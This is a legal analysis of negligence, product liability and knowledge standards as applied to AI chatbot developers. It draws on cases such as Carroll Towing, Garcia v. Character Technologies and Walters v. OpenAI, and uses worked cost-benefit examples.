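Judges define the duty of care so broadly that defendants rarely contest it, as Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway held that releasing the app created a duty of care. Judge Kuhl relied partly on *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023) when she let the negligence claims against social media companies proceed in October 2023. In *Hacala*, a pedestrian tripped over a rental scooter, and a California appeals court held that the rental company had to use care in making its scooters available to the public. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, ridiculed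 the comparison and warned that a duty of care over speech would lead platforms to block too much for fear of liability. This objection is stronger against a duty to screen users' posts than against a duty to check users' ages.

A passerby need not rescue a stranger, and a company usually has no duty to stop one person from attacking another. Choi notes that courts make an exception if the defendant had custody of the attacker or actively increased the danger. The suits over the Florida State University shooting may depend on that exception. OpenAI calls the shooting a third party's crime, so the plaintiffs will need to show that ChatGPT made it more likely or more deadly.

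Developers will also argue that nobody could have foreseen what their models did. Choi finds this argument strongest when someone else has retrained the model and substantially changed its behavior. He finds it weak when the developer says only that the model is unpredictable, because releasing an unpredictable system without proper controls is itself careless. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on AI agents that injure people, likewise rejects the defense that the exact chain of events was too novel or obscure to predict.

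### Financial losses and the school districts

Courts are much less willing to let plaintiffs recover when they have lost only money. Four school districts, in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington, sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube over the cost of dealing with students' mental health problems. In November 2026 a California appeals court declined to revive their negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. At the August hearing, the judges had questioned whether negligence law covers expenses that arise from harm to someone else, according to Dinzeo's (2026) *California court questions schools districts' bid to recover social media costs*.

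Judge Kuhl had dismissed the claims in June 2024. Her reasons are in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024). The districts wanted compensation for counseling, extra supervision, and sleeves to block the signals of students' phones. These were purely economic losses, meaning that they did not result from an injury to the district's own property or to a person suing. California generally does not compensate such losses in negligence, and she concluded that Rhode Island and Florida law also barred these claims. (The Washington district had sued only for nuisance.)

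Kuhl mainly worried that liability would have no natural limit. If public schools could sue, so could private schools, colleges, employers whose staff missed work, and public health services. She compared the districts to Southern California businesses that lost customers when residents moved away from a large gas leak nearby. The California Supreme Court had denied those businesses compensation in 2019, although some had clearly suffered. One district reported physical damage, a sink that a student had torn from a bathroom wall, but Kuhl thought such claims were either too remote from the companies' conduct or barred by Section 230.

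The federal judge handling the parallel cases disagreed. In the *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California), she called negligence a "flexible mechanism" and let most of the districts' theories proceed, within limits set by Section 230 and the First Amendment. In February 2026 she refused to dismiss a Kentucky district's claims before trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools* (2026). Meta settled with that district in May, leaving about 1,200 others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* (2026). Federal judges normally follow a state's appeals courts on questions of that state's law, so the November ruling could weaken the California districts' federal claims, but it matters less for districts elsewhere.

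AI developers benefit from the same rule. A school that spends more on supervision because its students depend on chatbots would have trouble suing in California, and so would an employer whose staff lose sleep because of one. The rule may also block claims by more direct victims. If a model told to make money hacked into bank accounts, for example, the account holders would lose only money. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes an exception that would extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. This addresses part of Kuhl's worry, because the victims of a theft are easier to count than everyone affected by a mental health crisis.

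### Learned Hand's formula

The best-known account of how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the lines holding a row of barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge. The *Anna C* sank with a cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been aboard had gone ashore the day before.

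Hand compared three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P), and the size of the loss if the accident happened (L). The owner is careless if

B < P × L.

Hand decided that in a crowded wartime harbor the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours. He did not put a number on any of the three quantities.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the burden of a precaution should be compared with how much it reduces expected harm. A $20 million safeguard may be a poor choice even if the flaw it addresses does $500 million of damage, because it might prevent only a tiny part of that damage. A plaintiff therefore has to identify a particular precaution and show what it would have achieved.

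Jurors rarely see the formula. Their instructions usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, and jurors can weigh factors that are hard to quantify, such as a child's vulnerability. Lawyers and judges use the formula mainly to organize the evidence and to test whether a verdict makes sense.

Choi explains that in an AI case, everyone who builds models, from an unpaid hobbyist to a well-paid expert, would have to know the techniques that a reasonably prudent modeler knows. A developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common test, but it would not have to adopt research that few people had put into practice. The standard can still vary with the job, so a court might compare someone who designs models to a person with a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data to an ordinary graduate.

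### The risk-utility test

If the chatbot is a product, the plaintiff can challenge its design instead of the company's conduct. Many courts then apply the risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits compared with a feasible alternative. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court said a jury may weigh how grave and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users.

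These are nearly the same quantities Hand used. The gravity and likelihood of the danger correspond to L and P, and the cost of the safer design and any loss of usefulness make up B. A plaintiff who can prove that a company carelessly omitted a safeguard can usually describe the model with that safeguard as the reasonable alternative design.

The remaining differences can decide a case. In a California design-defect case, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, whereas in a negligence case the plaintiff carries the burden of proof throughout. The *Barker* court also let juries judge a design with hindsight, which negligence law does not allow. If researchers discovered, a year after a model's release, a danger in long conversations that nobody could have found earlier, the company would not have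 been negligent at release, but a California jury might still find the design defective.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot has 200 million weekly users and a flaw that causes one serious injury for every 20 million user-weeks (one person using it for one week). If the company leaves the flaw in place for ten weeks, there are 2 billion user-weeks of use and 100 expected injuries. At a loss of $5 million per injury, the expected harm is $500 million.

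A safeguard would cost the company $20 million and prevent 40% of the injuries, worth $200 million. Omitting it is plainly careless if the $20 million is the whole burden. But safeguards can also make a product worse for people who were never in danger. The chatbot might refuse harmless questions, interrupt a novelist writing about suicide, or respond more slowly. The answer depends on how much value the average user loses in this way each week:

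| Value lost per user-week | Users' total loss | Total burden | Harm prevented | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $20 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 5 cents | $100 million | $120 million | $200 million | Yes |
| 10 cents | $200 million | $220 million | $200 million | No |

The answer changes at 9 cents. A difference too small for most users to notice would determine whether the company was careless, because the company must multiply that difference by 2 billion.

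A plaintiff who saw these figures would look for a narrower safeguard. Suppose the company applies it only to very long conversations, which account for 5% of user-weeks. At 10 cents per user-week, users lose $10 million, and the total burden is $30 million if the engineering still costs $20 million. Even if the narrower version prevents only half as many injuries as the broad one, it saves $100 million. Omitting it is therefore careless, although omitting the broad version was not. In a real case, much of the expert evidence would probably address whether such a version existed.

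Some of these inputs are easy to obtain. The company's records would show how many people used the chatbot and for how long, and its budgets would show roughly what the safeguard cost. Juries routinely put money values on injuries, and so do regulators. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values each death that a safety rule prevents at more than $13 million.

The injury rate is much harder to estimate. If the injuries in the example were suicides, an extra 100 deaths might not stand out from ordinary variation. At the worldwide rate of about 9 per 100,000 people a year, roughly 3,500 of the 200 million users would die by suicide in ten weeks even if the chatbot had no flaw. Transcripts would help identify individual cases, but a disturbing transcript does not prove that the person would otherwise have lived. In a 1949 case, *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand himself complained that statistics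 on the probability of an accident were never available. AI companies have far more data than barge owners did, but they can usually count bad responses, not injuries.

The company could estimate how well the safeguard works by testing it on simulated conversations, or by running a controlled trial in which only some users get it. The trial would provide good evidence, but people might reasonably object to leaving the other users unprotected once the company believed the safeguard worked.

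The value users lose is the least certain number. A company can measure whether users leave or complain after a change, but it can't easily measure what a slightly more cautious answer is worth to them. It also has an interest in a high estimate. Some of the loss should probably not count, such as the frustration of a user who wanted help hurting someone. A court might sensibly give little weight to a claimed loss that the company never tried to measure before the lawsuit.

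### What ordinary users expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. The plaintiff may not have to do a cost-benefit analysis. In the example, a company whose users lose 10 cents a week could pass the risk-utility test but fail this one if the jury concluded that ordinary consumers don't expect a homework assistant to encourage suicide.

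States differ on when plaintiffs can use the consumer expectations test. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court reserved it for dangers that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, but they have no settled expectation about how its frame should bend in a complicated crash. The Florida Supreme Court kept the test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to require plaintiffs to prove a reasonable alternative design in every case. That ruling helps the families suing OpenAI in Florida if the court treats ChatGPT as a product.

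A chatbot that urges a child to die looks like the exploding car. A model that misjudges a rare drug interaction after a long technical exchange looks more like the bent frame, and a California court would probably want expert evidence. Users have no stable expectations about many failures between these two, because the products are new and change every few months. A company's notice that its chatbot makes mistakes may lower users' expectations of its accuracy, while advertising it as a caring companion raises their expectations of how it will treat someone in distress.

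### Warnings

A warning usually costs little, so the burden in Hand's formula is small when a plaintiff complains that one was missing. If a notice cost $100,000 and prevented just one of the 100 injuries in the example, omitting it would be careless.

Negligence and strict liability also nearly coincide for failures to warn. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a missing warning only if the best scientific knowledge available at the time would have revealed the risk. The remaining difference is that a manufacturer accused of negligence can argue that a reasonable company that knew of the risk would still not have warned of it, for example because the risk was very small.

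It is harder to tell whether a warning would have changed anything. Few people read the notice they click through when they sign up, and a person in crisis may not act on a warning that appears during a conversation. A warning to parents might be more effective. In any case, a warning does not normally excuse a developer that could have removed the danger at reasonable cost.

Many courts also require a manufacturer to warn about serious dangers it discovers after the sale, if it can identify and reach the users. A carmaker may have to trace owners who have moved or sold the car, but a company that hosts a chatbot can show every user a message the same day, so a delay is hard to justify.

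### What other developers do

Developers accused of carelessness often point out that their competitors did the same thing. Judge Learned Hand addressed that defense in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Hand held the tugs liable anyway, because good receivers were cheap and a whole industry might have been too slow to adopt them.

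Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, and it helps plaintiffs more than defendants. A company that skipped a test all its competitors run will struggle to argue that the test was impractical. If no company runs the test, the defendant can say that experts saw no need for it, but the jury may decide that the whole industry was careless. Custom is also weaker evidence when an industry has only a few large companies racing one another, since they may all omit the same precaution for the same commercial reason.

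*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), already have potential legal weight because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice rather than common practice. Choi agrees that official standards could help show what is unreasonable, and that complying with them could be persuasive evidence of care. But he doubts that the NIST framework will settle many cases. It lists broad principles and leaves the choice of thresholds to human judgment, and NIST acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure the risks. A plaintiff could use the framework to show that a company should have had some process for assessing danger, but would struggle to use it to show that a specific rate of harmful answers, such as three in a hundred, was too high.

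A company's own safety framework can be more damaging, because it is specific. If a developer publishes a rule that it will not release a model above a certain risk level and then does so, a jury will want to know why. Courts generally admit internal rules as evidence but do not treat them as the legal standard, since a company that promised more than reasonable care would otherwise be worse off than one that promised nothing. Lawyers still have an incentive to make these documents vague, because they can be used as evidence.

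### When a statute sets the standard

Sometimes a legislature has set the standard of care. Under negligence per se, a plaintiff can use a violation of a safety statute to establish a breach of duty. The statute must have been meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm the plaintiff suffered, and the violation must have caused the injury. In California, the violation creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. A defendant that complied with a statute can still be found negligent, because legislatures often set only a minimum.

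California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. As enacted, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage through a single incident. Only the state attorney general can seek its penalties. A family suing over one suicide would have difficulty using a violation to establish negligence per se, since the legislature was trying to prevent a different kind of harm. The company's framework would still be useful evidence of what it knew how to do.

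SB 243, which took effect on the same day, fits such a case much better. It covers companion chatbots, which provide human-like social interaction. An operator must maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI and remind the user to take breaks. Someone injured by a violation can sue directly for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, so the plaintiff may not need negligence per se. An operator can argue that a general assistant is not a companion chatbot, or that an imperfect protocol still satisfies the law. California added to these duties in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed child safety bills that, according to Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids*, require AI companies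 to implement guardrails against teen suicide and self-harm.

New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and is also mostly about catastrophes. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state attorney general enforces it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments, under which it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

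A court will apply the statute in force when the company acted. Sewell Setzer, for example, died almost two years before SB 243 took effect. In cases about conduct that predates these laws, plaintiffs have to prove what reasonable care required without relying on them.

### Ordinary negligence, professional custom or strict liability

Scholars disagree about whether this system suits AI. Choi prefers negligence to product liability because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain models. But he thinks a single standard of reasonable care may be too hard to define while methods are changing quickly and experts disagree. He suggests courts might treat AI developers more like doctors and lawyers, who are liable only if they depart from the customs of their profession. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following one accepted by a respectable minority is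 enough to meet the standard.

Under this standard, experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, and some practices would be indefensible under any school of thought. Choi wants a list of the worst ones, like those that already exist for cybersecurity. *AI Malpractice* (2024), his longer article, notes that public oversight of AI has so far relied mostly on private governance and self-regulation. This reliance is also the main reason to be wary of his proposal. Doctors are numerous, licensed and mostly not in a race with one another, but if a handful of AI companies define the custom, they can protect themselves by all skipping the same precaution, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do. Choi sees signs that AI developers may converge on standard methods, since they form a small community using similar techniques. In that case there would be less need to replace ordinary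 reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence, with changes. He argues that it is general enough to cover systems that act as tools, speakers and agents, and that it better accounts for benefits to people other than the developer. The invented example shows why counting those benefits could matter. Under strict liability, the company would owe $500 million without the broad safeguard and $300 million with it, so it would spend $20 million on the safeguard to save $200 million. If its users pay nothing and stay anyway, the company can ignore the $200 million of value that they lose at 10 cents a week, and it will install a safeguard that does slightly more harm than good. A court applying Hand's formula would count the users' loss.

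A drawback of negligence is that, at 10 cents a week, the company in the same example may leave out the broad safeguard and, if no narrower one exists, pay nothing to the 100 people its product injures. Supporters of strict liability think the company should pay them as a cost of doing business. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces this view to Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle. Traynor argued that manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against them more easily than an injured customer can bear the loss.

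Gabriel Weil, a law professor, applies a version of this argument to advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so a company could take every recognized precaution and still cause enormous harm. An injured person might be unable to name anything the company should have done differently. Courts deciding negligence cases also examine precautions one at a time and seldom ask whether a company should have built the model at all. Weil would therefore treat some AI development as abnormally dangerous. He would also allow punitive damages without proof of malice for near-catastrophes, because a company that causes an actual catastrophe may be unable to pay for it. Renee Henson, another legal scholar, defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI.

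Ramakrishnan offers a partial solution to the problem of proof by borrowing the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect when, for example, a new bottle explodes in someone's hand. If a model did something closely resembling a crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This would help the family of a user whom a chatbot coached toward suicide. It would do little to address Weil's other concern, since the jury would still be deciding whether the company was careless, not whether the whole project was too dangerous.

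Strict liability would weaken but not remove the incentive to avoid testing, since a test result can still help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the injury. Ramakrishnan regards this reluctance to test as a flaw in tort liability that judges cannot fix, and concludes that regulators or independent experts need to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Fathom, which publishes on AI policy, adds that jurors without technical training may have to decide, years later, which tests a company should have run in a young and messy field. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the opposite view of regulation, arguing that legislators are even worse placed to predict technology, that large companies will shape the rules, and that general principles such as negligence adapt better over time.

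Dickinson is right that a rule written for one generation of models can quickly become obsolete. But courts can adapt the law only after people have been injured, and litigation then takes years. When harms affect one user at a time, courts can learn from early cases, and later users may benefit. The argument for rules before release is much stronger for the catastrophes that worry Weil, because the first case could come too late.

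## How a company's knowledge and recklessness are proved

To prove recklessness or knowledge, a plaintiff usually has to show what particular people at the company had read or heard before they made a decision. Executives rarely admit to ignoring a danger, so lawyers reconstruct what happened from test reports, emails, complaint logs and the testimony of the staff who handled them.

### What puts a company on notice

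The developer's own test results are often the best evidence, because they are dated, specific and hard for the company to disown. Their weight depends on how closely the test resembled real use. If testers needed forty attempts and a contrived prompt to make the model fail, the company can argue that ordinary users would never see the failure. That argument is much weaker if the model failed when testers typed what a lonely teenager might type.

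A warning from an employee shows that someone at the company understood what a result meant. But employees at large companies raise many warnings, and the jury will hear most about the one that came true. It would be fair to ask how many similar warnings were false alarms, and what managers did with this one. A manager who gave reasons for discounting the warning, even mistaken ones, may only have been careless, but one who accepted that the danger was serious and replied that the launch date could not move has given the plaintiff evidence of conscious disregard.

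Judges often let a jury see users' complaints as proof that the company was warned, even if the plaintiff cannot prove that each complaint was true. Earlier incidents must resemble the plaintiff's, though courts tend to be less strict about this when the incidents are used only to show that the company was warned. The National Law Review's *California Appellate Court Vacates $15 Million Punitive Damages Award* lists evidence that has helped support punitive damages in California, including emails, internal reports and a failure to return a plaintiff's calls about a product's safety.

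Published research mainly shows what a company should have known, which is enough for negligence. To prove actual awareness, the plaintiff needs to show that someone at the company read the research, for example because a company researcher cited it. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, argue that fabricated legal citations are a foreseeable engineering risk and not a random glitch. They base this on a deliberately simplified model with one attention head, whereas real language models have many. A plaintiff could use such work to show that some fabrication was foreseeable, but not that a developer expected a particular false citation.

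A company cannot easily deny having seen a letter from a regulator. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies about chatbots that had sexualized conversations with children. A company that received the letter would struggle to claim later that nobody there had thought of the risk. But a letter sent to a dozen companies does not prove that any particular product had the flaw.

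All this evidence counts only against decisions made after it arrived, so a complaint in June cannot make a release in March reckless.

### Adding up what employees knew

Ordinary negligence is easy to attribute to a company, because an employer is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. To prove recklessness or knowledge, the plaintiff usually needs a person whose state of mind the law will treat as the company's. Under general agency principles, the law treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's job. A safety engineer's knowledge of a safety flaw would therefore count as the company's, at least for compensatory damages.

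An automated monitor is a tool and not an employee, so an alert that nobody opened probably does not give the company knowledge. The alert is still good evidence of what the company should have known. If managers built a monitor to find users in danger and assigned nobody to read its alerts, they might be reckless, since they knew some alerts would be real.

A company's knowledge is harder to determine when its employees each know only some of the relevant facts. Suppose an engineer knows that a chatbot's safeguards weaken after a hundred messages, a product manager knows that many teenagers have conversations that long, and a support worker has read complaints about self-harm, but nobody has put the three facts together.

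In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and the court worried that companies could otherwise escape liability by dividing information among departments. Another federal appeals court rejected this approach in 2010, in a case about false claims for government money, because it could make a company liable for fraud when no employee had a guilty state of mind.

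The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). The newspaper printed an advertisement containing errors that articles in its own files would have exposed. The Court held that having those articles did not prove that the newspaper knew of the errors, because the people there who were responsible for publishing the advertisement had to have the necessary state of mind.

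The critics of adding up different employees' knowledge seem right about recklessness. A company cannot consciously disregard a danger that nobody there has recognized, even if three departments each hold one of the facts that would reveal it. But failing to connect those facts may well be negligent, particularly for an AI company that could use its own models to search complaints and test reports cheaply. If managers separated the departments so that nobody would connect the facts, the managers' own state of mind is enough to support a more serious charge.

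### Officers, directors and managing agents

California's rule for punitive damages is stricter. An officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice, or have authorized or ratified an employee's malicious conduct. An engineer's decision to ignore a dangerous test result would not be enough if the engineer had no real authority over company policy.

*Romo v. Ford Motor Co.* (2002) shows how a plaintiff can meet this requirement. An appeals court upheld the finding of malice even though no evidence showed that a specific executive had approved the dangerous design of the vehicle in which the victims died. Ford had information about the risk that would ordinarily have reached the executives of the relevant division, and those executives had the power to decide whether to build the vehicle that way. The court thought it hard to imagine proving malice in a large corporation without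 "piecing together" what its managing agents knew and did. A higher court later vacated the decision on other grounds.

In *Morgan v. J-M Manufacturing* (2021), the plaintiff relied on *Romo* and lost a $15 million punitive award. At trial the plaintiff had referred to the company only as "they", and the appeals court searched the record for a policymaker with the required state of mind and found none. The National Law Review explains that the court refused to relax the burden of proof just because the defendant was large. Under these cases a plaintiff can prove by inference what executives knew, but those executives must be people who set policy.

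AI developers sometimes make their knowledge easier to prove by writing down who decides on a launch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal advisory group reviews evidence about severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A plaintiff could use that procedure to argue, as in *Romo*, that a test result must have reached those leaders. But the framework mainly covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so most evidence about sycophancy or self-harm would fall outside the procedure.

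California's SB 53 creates another way to show what a company's leaders knew. The largest developers must let certain employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and must generally share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive who received such a report would find it hard to argue later that only junior staff had known of the warning.

### *Walters v. OpenAI* and the known tendency to err

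Every developer knows that its model sometimes gives wrong answers. In May 2025, a Georgia trial court considered whether that knowledge was enough to establish fault. Judge Tracie Cason decided that there was nothing for a jury to try. She had evidence before her, unlike the judges who have ruled on early motions in other chatbot cases.

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was wrong and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway.

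Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would produce falsehoods. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, since no developer could then operate a language model, "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors". According to Goldman in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and offered none.

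As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice". Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that this requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably circulating false information. This standard has nothing to do with spite and differs from malice under California's punitive damages statute. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to reduce errors, and Walters called no expert to dispute this. Cason also relied on the warnings, writing that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate (quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, 2025).

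The warnings proved that OpenAI knew its model produced false statements, but they helped its defense because OpenAI had told users about the flaw and worked to reduce it. Goldman reads the decision as implying that any such work defeats a claim of actual malice, which would go too far. If Walters had complained and OpenAI had let the model keep repeating the same accusation, general efforts to improve accuracy would be little evidence of whether OpenAI knew the accusation was false.

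*Walters* is one trial court's decision in an unusually weak case, and the plaintiff conceded that he had no actual damages. Goldman points out that OpenAI is so large that it practically sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. A better-prepared plaintiff could have called an expert to testify that the whole industry was careless, as Learned Hand found in the tugboat case. But Cason's reasoning about general knowledge would carry over to a suit for physical injury, so a family would have to identify something that a careful developer would have done, and could not rely only on general knowledge that chatbots fail.

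### Helping someone else do wrong

Plaintiffs must prove more when they accuse a company of helping someone else commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew the group was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. To be liable for aiding and abetting, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in a wrong to help it succeed. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, general knowledge that terrorists might be using a service open to everyone was not enough.

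The Court applied the same reasoning in 2025 to Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The justices had little doubt that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling guns illegally. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales, or plausibly alleged that the manufacturers knew which dealers were responsible.

Cox, the internet provider sued in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, had much more specific information. Over about two years, Cox, which had some six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices identifying connections that people had used to share music illegally. It warned and suspended some customers but cut off only 32 for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but on March 25, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court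 held that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, which means helping others violate copyright.

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the majority seemingly rejected a test based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years.

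Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new limit. They would have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, in which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. Sotomayor gave the example of someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will use it to shoot someone. Cox did not know enough for that inference because it could identify a connection but not whether a parent, a child or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password had used it.

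A developer whose chatbot helped a user plan a crime will rely on these cases, but two differences from Cox could matter. The developer can usually link a conversation to an account and read what the user wrote, so its staff can gain the specific knowledge that Cox lacked. Its model also writes advice for that user, whereas Cox carried everyone's data in the same way. Still, no employee chose the advice, so a plaintiff would struggle to show that the company meant the crime to succeed.

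These cases do not decide negligence or product claims, in which the plaintiff alleges that the developer was itself careless or sold a defective product. The 163,148 notices Cox received could not prove that it wanted people to infringe, but a similar number of complaints about self-harm would be strong evidence that a chatbot company had notice of a danger.

### What Google allegedly knew in 2021

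In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted a much looser connection between general concerns and knowledge. The company's founders had earlier worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. According to the court's summary of the allegations, they asked Google to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Google still encouraged the two founders to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later.

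Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, and Conway let the claim proceed. In a passage that Goldman quotes, she found that Garcia's allegations supported a plausible inference that Google had "actual knowledge" that Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

The inference is weak because the employees' words came from a published academic paper about language models in general. By the same reasoning, almost every developer that had read the paper would know that its rivals' chatbots were defective. The concerns also predated the app and did not specifically address sexual messages, missing age checks or suicide. Google's refusal to release LaMDA was better evidence for Garcia, because it suggested that managers had taken the danger seriously enough to act on it. That might justify letting her look for more documents, which is all the ruling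 did, but it would be weak proof at trial, particularly after the Supreme Court's decision in the gun case two weeks later.

Conway called the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants knew of the app's inherent risks, but she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because, as Law360 reports, Garcia had not properly alleged outrageous conduct.

### Willful blindness and the test nobody ran

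The leading modern account of willful blindness comes from a patent dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied everything except the cosmetic features of a fryer made by its French competitor SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where SEB's products carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's design, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent.

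SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing retailers to infringe a patent, a claim that requires proof that Pentalpha knew the retailers' acts were infringing. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that willful blindness could satisfy this requirement. A defendant is willfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". The Court considered this harder to prove than recklessness or negligence. It rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference to a known risk" as too easy to meet, but upheld the verdict because Pentalpha's conduct satisfied the stricter test.

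Failing to run a test would rarely be enough to meet that standard. A developer that did not think of testing long conversations lacks the necessary belief. One that thought of it but spent the time on other tests has some belief, but may not have deliberately tried to stay ignorant. The case is stronger if a trial run of twenty conversations produces six alarming replies, and a manager cancels the full test and tells staff to stop writing about it. A developer that hires outside evaluators but hides its users' complaints from them would resemble Pentalpha even more closely.

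Even then, the manager would be treated as knowing only what the test would have shown, which is that the model encourages self-harm in long conversations. Willful blindness about that flaw does not establish that the manager was practically certain a particular user would die, so in an injury case it would usually help the plaintiff prove recklessness, not intent.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows how ignorance can become culpable. The lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Restrepo and colleagues explain that the judge sanctioned them for consciously avoiding contrary information and continuing to vouch for the decisions after others had questioned them, rather than for using ChatGPT.

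*Global-Tech* was a patent case, and state courts need not adopt its test in tort cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests that the test could extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

### Does the law punish developers who look?

A developer may prefer not to test its model because the results would be such good evidence against it. In an invented example, a company strongly suspects a flaw that will injure ten people, causing each a $5 million loss. An inexpensive test would confirm the flaw, and a $40 million fix would prevent all ten injuries. The fix is worth making because the injuries would cost $50 million. Each victim has a 30% chance of winning in court if the company never tested. If it tested and released the model unchanged, the chance is 60%, and each victim who wins also receives $10 million in punitive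 damages.

| The company's choice | Chance that each victim wins | Award to each winner | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | 30% | $5 million | $15 million |
| Test and release unchanged | 60% | $15 million | $90 million |
| Test and fix | No injuries | None | $40 million |

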